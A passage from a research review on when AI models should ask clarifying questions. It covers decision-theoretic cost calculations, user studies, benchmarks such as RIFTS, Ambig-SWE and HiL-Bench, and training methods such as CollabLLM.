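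The best policy therefore depends on how visible the model's assumptions are. A model that states its assumption in the first line can ask clarifying questions less often than one that mentions it halfway down a page.

Some evidence suggests that 80% is optimistic. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people read recommendations, some of which broke a requirement displayed beside them. Those who had answered no clarifying questions said afterwards that they had noticed 50% of these errors. Nothing in the text pointed to the errors, so people might notice a clearly stated assumption more often. But even when people reported noticing an error, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases across the whole experiment.

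Corrections can also be incomplete. In Tang, Fan and colleagues' study, 43% of participants' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it. This may be partly because the rules required participants to answer only questions about specific things.

People also sometimes answer clarifying questions wrongly. In an online experiment in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 12% to 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If 15% of answers about the dinner date were wrong, asking would lose 2.2 minutes in total, only slightly less than guessing silently. People presumably know the date of their own dinner better than the details of a product, but for some questions the rate of wrong answers could decide whether asking is worthwhile.

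### A conversation with a partly hidden goal

The dinner example involves a single choice, whereas a conversation involves a series of them. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, model it as a partially observable decision process, in which the chatbot has to make choices without seeing everything that matters:

1. The user has a goal and puts only part of it into the first message.
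2. The chatbot chooses a reply based on the conversation so far.
3. The user responds, which may reveal more of the goal.
4. This continues until the user stops, and the chatbot's score depends on how well the conversation served the goal and how much effort it took.

A clarifying question has no immediate value in the turn where the chatbot asks it, but it can make later replies better. A chatbot that tries to maximise the value of its next reply will therefore ask too few questions. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that preference training encourages this.

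The paper compares four main ways a chatbot can respond: answering directly, giving a long answer that covers many possibilities, asking up to three questions, or "interrogating" the user with more than three. The researchers invented users with preferences about films and had them ask GPT-4 for recommendations without stating all of their preferences. Even for the vaguest requests, which included at most one preference, GPT-4 usually answered directly. Starting with a few questions led to better recommendations in the second turn, especially for these requests.

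Asking a few questions also took the least effort, which the paper measured by the number of words in the chatbot's reply. That measure counts the user's reading but not their typing, so it understates the effort questions require. A language model simulated the users and answered whatever it could. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unwilling or unable to answer, and that some may not find better recommendations worth the effort.

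### Ambiguity that depends on the model

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has at least two correct answers: Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this ambiguity in the world from the ambiguity that a particular model faces. A model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means. On their account, a model that knows only one should give it, and a model that knows neither should decline to answer.

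To apply this rule, the researchers must find out which answers a model knows. They have the model list possible answers several times, then rewrite the question to fit each one, for example by adding "in the 1967 film". The model answers each rewritten question repeatedly, and an answer counts as known if the model reliably gives it. The number of known answers determines whether the model should decline, answer or ask. On factual questions, this method chose between the three better than most alternatives, including simply telling the model the rule. The method can't detect a factual error that the model repeats consistently.

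The rule for a model that knows only one answer is questionable. A model may know that there was a 2016 film without knowing who was in it, and the researchers note that their measure leaves out readings a model recognises but can't answer. If the user means the 2016 film, "Sterling Holloway" is wrong. Asking could still help, because the user's reply would show whether the model needs to look up the cast or admit that it doesn't know. The simplest remedy is to name the film in the answer, as in "In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway." Someone who meant the 2016 film will probably notice the mismatch at once.

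### High stakes and actions that can't be undone

Dong and colleagues say the decision to ask should depend on how unclear the request is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much effort a question takes. They tested the second factor with a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and making the right medical diagnosis earned 10. If asking a question deducts 0.1 points and would settle the matter, it is worth asking about the animal when the chance of error is above 10%, and about the disease when it is above 1%. A model that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level can't make this distinction.

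Their method has a model estimate the probability of each possible intention, simulate the user's answers to several candidate questions, and calculate which question, if any, is worth asking. It matched or beat the best of the other methods in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned some of those methods for each task. But the calculation still depends on the model's probabilities. If a model is 95% sure of the wrong reading, as the models in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game often seemed to be, the calculation will show little benefit from asking.

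Stating an assumption loses most of its advantage when the action is irreversible. If an agent sends the dinner invitation itself and reports the date afterwards, the user may notice the mistake immediately but will still spend eight minutes fixing it. The expected loss is then 2.4 minutes again. If the mistake would take 800 minutes to fix instead of eight, as deleting the wrong files might, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 800. No model can estimate its chance of error that precisely, so a fixed rule to ask before such actions makes more sense than a calculation.

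An agent can sometimes avoid asking by choosing an action the user can undo, such as moving files to a folder instead of deleting them. Horvitz similarly recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested whether a method based on this kind of calculation adapts when users can correct the assistant. They compared a setting where the assistant's first answer was final with one where a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, their method asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. Both figures rose with every other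 method they compared. The simulated user was designed to object whenever an answer missed the intended meaning, which favours acting first. Questions would be more valuable with real users who overlook mistakes.

Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini above its low setting did not have the same effect as an explicit calculation. The model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and not consistently. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer instead of considering whether to ask.

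### When a tool can supply the detail

If a search or a look at the user's calendar is likely to settle the matter, the model should try that before asking, because it takes almost no effort from the user. Anthropic told Claude to do this in its April 2026 system prompt. The user's past behaviour can also make some questions unnecessary. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the model saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds, so it could infer some of their preferences and ask only about the rest.

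A tool may return an answer that looks complete but is out of date. In the ride-planning task, the records have the first vehicle due back at 11:40, but the person in charge knows that it must return by 10:00 today, and nothing in the records shows the change. Tang, Fan and colleagues built their tasks around facts of this kind, which only a person can supply. When the models had to ask for these facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

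A tool can also make a clarifying question more necessary. A model that knows only about the 1967 snake can look up the 2016 one, and it then has two correct answers to choose between.

### Users who don't yet know what they want

The formula assumes that the user has a preference and can report it. Someone planning a first holiday in Japan may not know whether they would rather stay in cities or in the mountains. Their answer would be close to a guess, and a model that relied on it could do worse than one that offered a varied plan.

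For these users, a draft may reveal more than a question would, because people can often react to an example before they can describe what they want. The draft may also be good enough to use as it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include the value of the user's reaction in their calculation by crediting an action for the corrections it may prompt.

A question can also help people decide if it explains the choice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a drawback of each. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) found that when people responded to a question from the search engine Bing, they clicked on more than one of the suggested answers 7.3% of the time, which suggests that some people use these questions to explore their options.

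### Do users welcome questions?

People mostly accept questions that are specific and few. Bing showed clarifying questions above its search results, each with up to five answers to click. Zamani and colleagues analysed more than 74 million of these displays and found that people were much more likely to respond to questions that suited their particular search, such as "Who are you shopping for?", than to generic ones such as "What would you like to know about…?" The most popular type of question got up to six times as many responses as the least popular. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also reports that specific questions work better than generic ones.

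The two studies' findings seem to conflict on which searches benefit most from a clarifying question. In the 2024 study, short and ambiguous searches benefited most. On Bing, people responded to questions more often after long searches, and about twice as often when a search had one clear subject with several aspects as when its words were ambiguous. Zamani and colleagues suggest that people ignore questions about ambiguous searches because these often have one dominant meaning, which the top results already cover. That fits the dinner calculation, in which guessing is better than asking if the guess is likely enough to be right. The studies also measured different things, since a click shows interest in a question but not whether the question helped.

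Searches in which people responded to a clarifying question ended in dissatisfaction 16.6% less often. This doesn't show that the questions caused the difference, because people may have responded mainly when the question was a good one.

A search engine's question is also easier to ignore than a chat model's. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that search users can skip the question and go straight to the links. When a chat model asks a question instead of answering, the user has nothing else to read. Evidence from search engines therefore applies best to chat models that answer first and add a question at the end.

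People will answer many questions if they can see the point. In the 2020 product experiment, participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. The participants had agreed to join a study and had a definite product to find, so they were probably more patient than someone who wants a quick answer.

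Zheng and colleagues' experiment, reported in November 2026, is closer to how people use chat models now. Its 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before each recommendation. This group rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They were also slightly more satisfied with the assistant than the other group (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7). The researchers had picked each question as the best of three candidates, so a chat model's own questions might be less popular.

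The questions also made people less careful. People who answered them spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged: no questions | Accepted unchanged: after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Contains an error | 39% | 52% |

Most of the added risk came from errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves, respect the answer, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. People seem to have treated the installation as settled once they had discussed it. They may also have been reassured because the recommendation visibly followed their answer. The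 experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The dinner calculation leaves out this loss of attention. People who had answered questions reported noticing 40% of the errors, compared with 50% for the others, although that difference could be chance. Suppose the difference is real, and one invitation in five contains a second mistake that takes two minutes to fix if the user notices it and eight if they don't. The drop in attention would then add an average of about seven seconds to the time lost by asking. If missing the second mistake meant 800 minutes of work instead of eight, the drop would add about 16 minutes, and guessing without asking would be the better choice.

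## How is clarification behaviour tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most tests of clarification give a model a request that is missing necessary information and check whether it asks for it. On these tests, models released up to early 2026 usually answered or acted too soon. The newest models do much better on one benchmark for coding agents, but their scores don't show whether they have learned when to ask or just ask more often.

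Suppose someone tells a model to count the "quick pit stops" in a database of motor races, and nobody has said how quick is quick. Researchers can score four things:

- whether the model notices that it needs a definition
- whether its question would get one ("Under how many seconds?" rather than "Any other requirements?")
- whether the final count is right
- how much effort the questions take

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Most of the models in Su and Cardie's study correctly labelled ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but answered them anyway. A model could also ask forty questions before giving the correct number of pit stops, and the user could have counted them by hand in that time.

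### RIFTS

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in the WildChat logs. Some of the messages call for a question and others don't, and the researchers decided which by looking at how the conversations continued:

1. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each user did in their next message, such as correcting the model or building on its answer.
2. The researchers trained a small Llama model, the forecaster, to predict that label from the user's message alone, without the reply.
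3. They kept messages for which the forecast was right, and chose the ones with the most confident forecasts.
4. They gave these messages to seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled every reply as a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither.

| What the forecaster predicted the user would do | Example | Correct reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | Suggest a name for a technical blog | Follow-up question | 1.6% |
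| Reword or correct | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question | 2.0% |
| Seek clarification | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question | 3.1% |
| None of these | Which of two slogans is better? | Neither | 96.1% |

The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% overall. That is below the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three kinds of reply, but close to the 24% a model would score if it never asked anything, since 139 of the 578 messages needed no question. A model that always asked for clarification would score 50%, because half of the messages called for it. The overall score therefore rewards indiscriminate asking, and the scores for the separate groups are more informative.

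The same problem affects the remedy that Shaikh and colleagues tried, which used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to ask. With this remedy, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, twice the score of the best unaided model but only four points more than always clarifying would score. The same kind of forecaster had also helped to select the messages, which gave the remedy an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere.

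The forecaster was only moderately accurate. Its AUROC, the measure used earlier for hedges, was 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Keeping only correct and confident forecasts should have removed many of the mistakes.

A more serious weakness is that RIFTS treats what a user did next as evidence of what the model should have done. Someone who gets a good name for a blog may ask for ten more, but RIFTS marks a model wrong if it supplies the name and stops. One message labelled as needing clarification is a request to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The researchers note that this group includes requests for current information, which the models of the time could not look up. A model with web search might now do better to answer the football request than to ask for clarification.

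### Measuring regret

A benchmark from July 2026 makes models pay for their questions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, took ambiguous questions such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" and listed the possible meanings of each, along with the details that distinguish them. Here the distinguishing detail would be the country. The test then runs as follows:

1. The software picks one meaning at random and hides it from the model.
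2. The model either answers or asks a question in its own words.
3. The software matches the question to one of the distinguishing details, or marks it as unsupported.
4. GPT-5 Nano, playing the user, replies.
5. The conversation continues until the model answers or has used up its five questions.

The reward for a conversation is *R* = *U* − *C* − *P*. *U* is 1 if the model ends up with the right meaning and 0 if not. *C* is a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes. *P* is the sum of fixed penalties for failures such as asking unsupported questions, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, and not answering by the end.

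Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the model's reward. The planner is a program that is given the possible meanings and the useful questions, but not which meaning the user has in mind. The table shows five of the 16 results on factual questions.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | *C* | *P* | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
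| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 5.23 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and received far more penalties. A test that counted only correct results would not have shown this difference.

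Ta and colleagues also compare each model's regret with that of the best immediate guess. A score of 0 means matching the planner, and 1 means doing no better than that guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.56, so it gained less than half of what good questions could have added. Most of the other models scored between 0.6 and 1.

Regret adds little information beyond the plain reward in these results. The planner's reward works out to almost exactly 1 for each model in the table, so regret is close to 1 minus the model's reward. A model that has to write out its questions and answers cannot match a planner that gets nearly everything right with almost no penalty.

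The token penalty is also a poor measure of over-asking because it leaves out the user's effort. K2-Think V2 asked three times as many questions as Gemini, but its penalty was 33 times as large. Long reasoning text probably accounts for most of that difference, and it would not have bothered a user who never saw it. A six-word question adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the user has to search through old emails to answer it.

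### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Programmers can check code automatically, which makes it easier to measure whether a question improved the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) began with 500 real software problem reports that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o wrote a shortened version of each, leaving out details that a programmer would need. The researchers compared how many problems an agent fixed with the complete report, the shortened report, and the shortened report plus a simulated user who had the complete one.

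Every model fixed more problems when it had to ask questions than when it had only the shortened report, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on complete reports, compared with about 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku and only 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The models almost never asked questions without an explicit instruction to do so.

In a separate test, the agents received either a complete or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions ranged from a remark that questions were allowed to a statement that they were critical to success. The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice.

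| Model | Didn't ask about a shortened report: neutral | Strong | Asked about a complete report: neutral | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong instruction, Llama missed the fewest shortened reports, but only because it asked about nearly everything. If the test had included only shortened reports, Llama would have looked like the best model. DeepSeek-V2 asked much less when told that questions were critical. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not explain it.

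Real reports are probably harder to sort than these shortened ones. According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, GPT-4o removed more code and error messages than people usually leave out, so the missing detail is easy to notice. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which few people reporting a problem would know.

The questions were difficult to score. GPT-4o rated the user's answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were, but every model except Llama got about 4. The models differed more clearly in how many questions they asked. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, yet they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there.

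### HiL-Bench

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI designed *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) so that agents discover most of the gaps while working. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One example is the undefined "quick pit stops".

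An agent can't solve these tasks by guessing. Elfeki and colleagues rejected any gap that a competent programmer could fill with a common default, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help. The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated colleague questions. The tool returns the missing fact if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise returns only "irrelevant question".

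The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it asks about. Then:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent therefore can't get a high Ask-F1 simply by asking many questions.

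Each task also has a checkable result. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | SQL: facts supplied | SQL: had to ask | Software: facts supplied | Software: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 69 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 85 | 5 |
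| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86 | 5 | 67 | 2 |

The GPT models asked about few of the gaps. Gemini found more of the gaps in the SQL tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on SQL (57.5%) and the worst on software (29.9%), so neither score alone would describe the model well.

The steep falls in the table partly reflect the design, because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, which had four on average. If it found each gap independently with that probability, it would find all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39%. A score this low is therefore compatible with an agent that notices most of the missing information, though it is still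 far from reliable.

Newer models score far higher. These are some of the results on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard as it stood on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
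| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The margins of error are about four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, across both kinds of task. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 has gone from 24% to 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20% to 35%. The testing has probably changed, which would explain part of the apparent progress. But the rise from the older models to the newest is much larger than 15 points, and the missing details are so hard to guess that the newest models must be asking about most of them.

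Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon still seem to perform worse when instructions are incomplete. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed both at about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, an ordinary software engineering test. On HiL-Bench, where tasks have missing information, they score 57% and 62% respectively. The tests also differ in their tasks and settings, so comparing the scores doesn't show exactly how much of the gap comes from missing information.

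The December list gives no Ask-F1 scores. If it ranks models only by the tasks they solve, it doesn't penalise them for asking too many questions, and the progress could come with a good deal of over-asking. Counting the best of three attempts also overstates the reliability of a model that asks the right questions only sometimes. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* uses a stricter measure, Pass^3, which normally means that all three attempts must succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67% for a single attempt and 58% on the stricter measure. It scores 80% on basic tasks and 46% on those that require disambiguation.

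### Do people do better?

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that models identified the user's intended task 22% to 32% of the time, while people did so 48% of the time. The model and human results come from different conditions, although the paper's summary describes the human study as having "the same setting".

In the experiment, a simulated user has a particular task in mind and starts with a vague request. For example, one user wants a toy excavator truck and begins with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant asks questions until it decides to start work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 similar tasks, one of which is the real one. It succeeds if it ranks the real task first when it stops asking. Picking at random would succeed 7% of the time.

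The figures of 22% to 32% are averages over 14 models for the vaguest requests, in three kinds of task:

- 22% for shopping
- 28% for professional documents
- 32% for work at a computer's command line

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. GPT-5.4 found the right product in 13% of shopping conversations and Qwen3.5-35B in 54%. GPT-5.4 usually stopped asking questions after one or two turns.

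The 48% comes from 50 people who each played the assistant in one shopping conversation. These conversations covered only five products, and the simulated users started with much more specific requests. On the same products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37%, so these are the fair scores to compare with 48%. With only 50 conversations, the lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance.

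The results depended heavily on the product. Nearly all the models did better than the people on dog treats, and most models scored 100%. On a travel mug, all but one of the models scored zero, while the people scored 18%. People came last on the paper's other main measure, which gives partial credit for ranking the right product high and deducts a little for each turn. People were more likely than the models to pick exactly the right product, but when they missed it, they probably ranked it lower than the models did.

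A further experiment gives better evidence that the people asked more useful questions. Dai and colleagues had the models pick the product using the conversations that the people had conducted. The median model's score rose from 25% to 49.5%, so the models could evidently use the information once someone else had obtained it.

### Weaknesses the tests share

| Test | Includes requests that need no question | Who answers the questions | What over-asking costs the model |
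|---|---|---|---|
| RIFTS | Yes, about a quarter | Nobody, since the test ends after one reply | A wrong mark on clear requests |
| Ambig-SWE, test of when to ask | Yes | GPT-4o, with the complete report | A wrong mark on complete reports |
| Ta and colleagues' regret test | No | GPT-5 Nano | A charge for tokens, and penalties for useless questions |
| HiL-Bench | No | A model that returns prepared facts | A lower Ask-F1, but no loss in tasks solved |
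| Dai and colleagues' test | No | A model that reveals the task gradually | A small deduction for each turn |

If every request in a test needs a clarifying question, the test can't show whether a model would handle a clear request without asking one. Penalising useless questions helps, but a test still needs clear requests, as Llama's results on Ambig-SWE show. Ta and colleagues also removed questions with one dominant meaning, such as what the footballer Neymar is known for, because asking about them would be unnatural. That makes sense for a test of how to clarify, but a model should answer those questions without asking, and the test can't check whether it does. They also made every remaining meaning equally likely, which makes guessing look worse than it would be with real users.

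Simulated users are usually too helpful. The one in Ambig-SWE has the complete report, and the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench never forgets a fact or loses patience. In the experiments described earlier, real people gave incomplete or wrong answers to a substantial share of questions. Ta and colleagues tested two models with less helpful users. Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when the replies were vague, although it asked almost twice as many questions, and to 0.40 when the user sometimes gave contradictory replies. Llama 4 Maverick started from nearly the same reward but fell only to 0.53 and 0.49, so a test with cooperative users would not have shown this clear difference between the models.

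Dai and colleagues checked their simulator against real people, which few teams do. They asked people to describe an Amazon purchase to one of three models, with about 25 people per model. The models identified the product in 41% of these conversations and 42% of the simulated ones. But these people already knew which product they meant, so the check doesn't cover the vague requests behind the 22% to 32%. The simulator's design also strongly affects the scores. When the researchers stopped it from revealing the user's wishes gradually, all three models scored higher and asked for less.

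Several tests also use a language model as the judge. GPT-4o-mini, which marks the replies in RIFTS, was less accurate at recognising clarification than at labelling turns overall. The judge in HiL-Bench does better. When Elfeki and colleagues compared it with human annotators, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. Even at that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴) unless it rephrased any rejected questions. The judge also rejects questions that are too broad, and answers only one part of a question that covers two gaps. A human colleague would probably answer both parts, or say what was unclear.

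Scoring a single reply, as RIFTS does, misses the benefit of a question because that benefit appears only later. The ratings used in preference training have the same drawback. Single-reply scoring also misses gaps that a model can't detect at the start. In Elfeki and colleagues' SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when its tools for doing so were removed.

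None of the five tests gives separate credit for a stated assumption. A model that counts the pit stops under three seconds and states that cutoff lets the user easily correct it, but HiL-Bench would treat this like a silent guess. In the dinner calculation, if the user would probably notice a mistake, stating the assumption was about as good as asking. A model that behaved sensibly by that standard could therefore score badly on all five tests.

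## Can models be trained to ask better questions?

Researchers have trained small models to ask more useful questions, and in two experiments with people, the trained models led to better results in less time. Teaching models when to ask has been less successful. Models trained on labelled examples usually make the right choice on similar test questions, but models trained on how conversations turn out have asked too often or stopped too soon.

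Ordinary preference training scores one reply at a time, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it leads to. Newer methods also count later turns, and differ mainly in how many. Few people would answer thousands of practice questions, so a language model, called a user simulator, usually stands in for the user during training.

### Learning from labelled examples

The simplest method is to train a model to imitate labelled examples, without taking later turns into account. Researchers collect requests, label each one as clear or ambiguous, and add a good question to the ambiguous ones. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes how IBM researchers did this with about 3,900 examples for products that search documents before answering. In 821 of the examples, the request looks ambiguous but isn't. For example, "When are the services of this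 division available?" is clear if the user has already said that she works in the Northeast division. When the researchers left these 821 examples out of training, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply.

The small trained model correctly classified 96.6% of the test requests as clear or ambiguous. It did better than seven models that were given only instructions, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Labelling every request as clear would have scored 73%. The test requests came from the same collection as the training examples, so the model may have learned one team's idea of ambiguity rather than a general skill.

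*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) replaces human labels, which are expensive, with disagreement between models. Several models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the request is probably unclear. To choose between possible questions, the method simulates the user's reply to each one and checks how much the disagreement shrinks.

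Models can also disagree because they lack a fact, such as the year a village church got its organ, or agree because they share a wrong assumption about what the user wants. The method partly allows for this by having another model check whether the request lacks information and a further model settle any conflict between the two signals.

### Looking one exchange ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a question by the answer that follows it:

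1. The researchers take a question to which annotators have given several answers, and treat each answer as what one user wants. For "Who played Annie?", three users might want the actresses from 1982, 1999 and 2014.
2. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. A simulated version of each user replies to each question, for example with "the 1999 one".
4. A model answers again, using the reply.
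5. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer is scored against the same users, and it wins any tie.
6. The researchers train the model to prefer the higher-scoring responses.

If the model knows all three actresses, asking "Which version?" scores 3 out of 3, while naming one actress scores 1 out of 3. If it knows only one of them, asking and answering directly both score 1 out of 3, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The training therefore favours a question only when the user's reply would help the model answer correctly.

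The table shows three small models' F1 scores on AmbigQA questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and compares the answers a model gave with the answers the users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
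| Always asks, then trained on the next exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the next exchange | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Looking one exchange ahead improved the questions for all three models, whereas a reward model trained on single replies helped Llama 2 and did little for the others. But asking also raised scores on questions with only one answer, from 31 to 43 for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help even when nothing is ambiguous. Another possible reason is that the simulated users knew the answer and hinted at it. The researchers counted replies that contained the answer as failures, but a reply can hint strongly at the answer without stating it.

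Models that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so for 56% to 61% of questions, but kept only about a third of the improvement. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from choosing at random and asking equally often. The method taught models to write better clarifying questions, but hardly improved their ability to recognise what people consider ambiguous.

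### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by how the conversation continues. A user simulator carries on from each possible reply, and the training software scores the resulting conversation:

*R* = *S* + *J* − min(*λT*, 1)

- *S* measures the final result, such as whether the code works.
- *J* is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for qualities such as how well the assistant engages the user.
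- *T* is the number of tokens in the conversation, and *λ* sets the cost of each one. The total penalty can't exceed 1.

The reward for a reply is the average of *R* over several simulated continuations. Running every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the simulation stops after a set number of turns, and looking two turns ahead was a good compromise.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user requested. The other asks what the user needs. A judge that saw only the replies preferred the code because it looked more complete. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

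The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and maths. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the same model instructed to ask questions, though the scores were low. Accuracy in maths rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working programs from 11% to 13%.

In the user study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the model with the instruction, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. They rated 57% of the documents they wrote with it 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original. The instruction alone worked less well, and one user complained that the assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model also sometimes asked for information that the user had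 already given, though the problem was milder.

Nobody else graded the documents. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how someone with a quick request would react to the questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model trained on coding with ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how common ambiguity is. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the training would add about four useful questions per 100 requests and about 16 needless ones.

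### Rewarding recovered details

In October 2026, M R and colleagues turned their formula for the value of a question into a training method. They start with a request that is complete and then remove parts of it, so they always know what the model should have found out:

1. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into at least 20 details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
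2. Software hides between 1 and 15 of the details, usually the more important ones, and a language model writes a short request from the rest.
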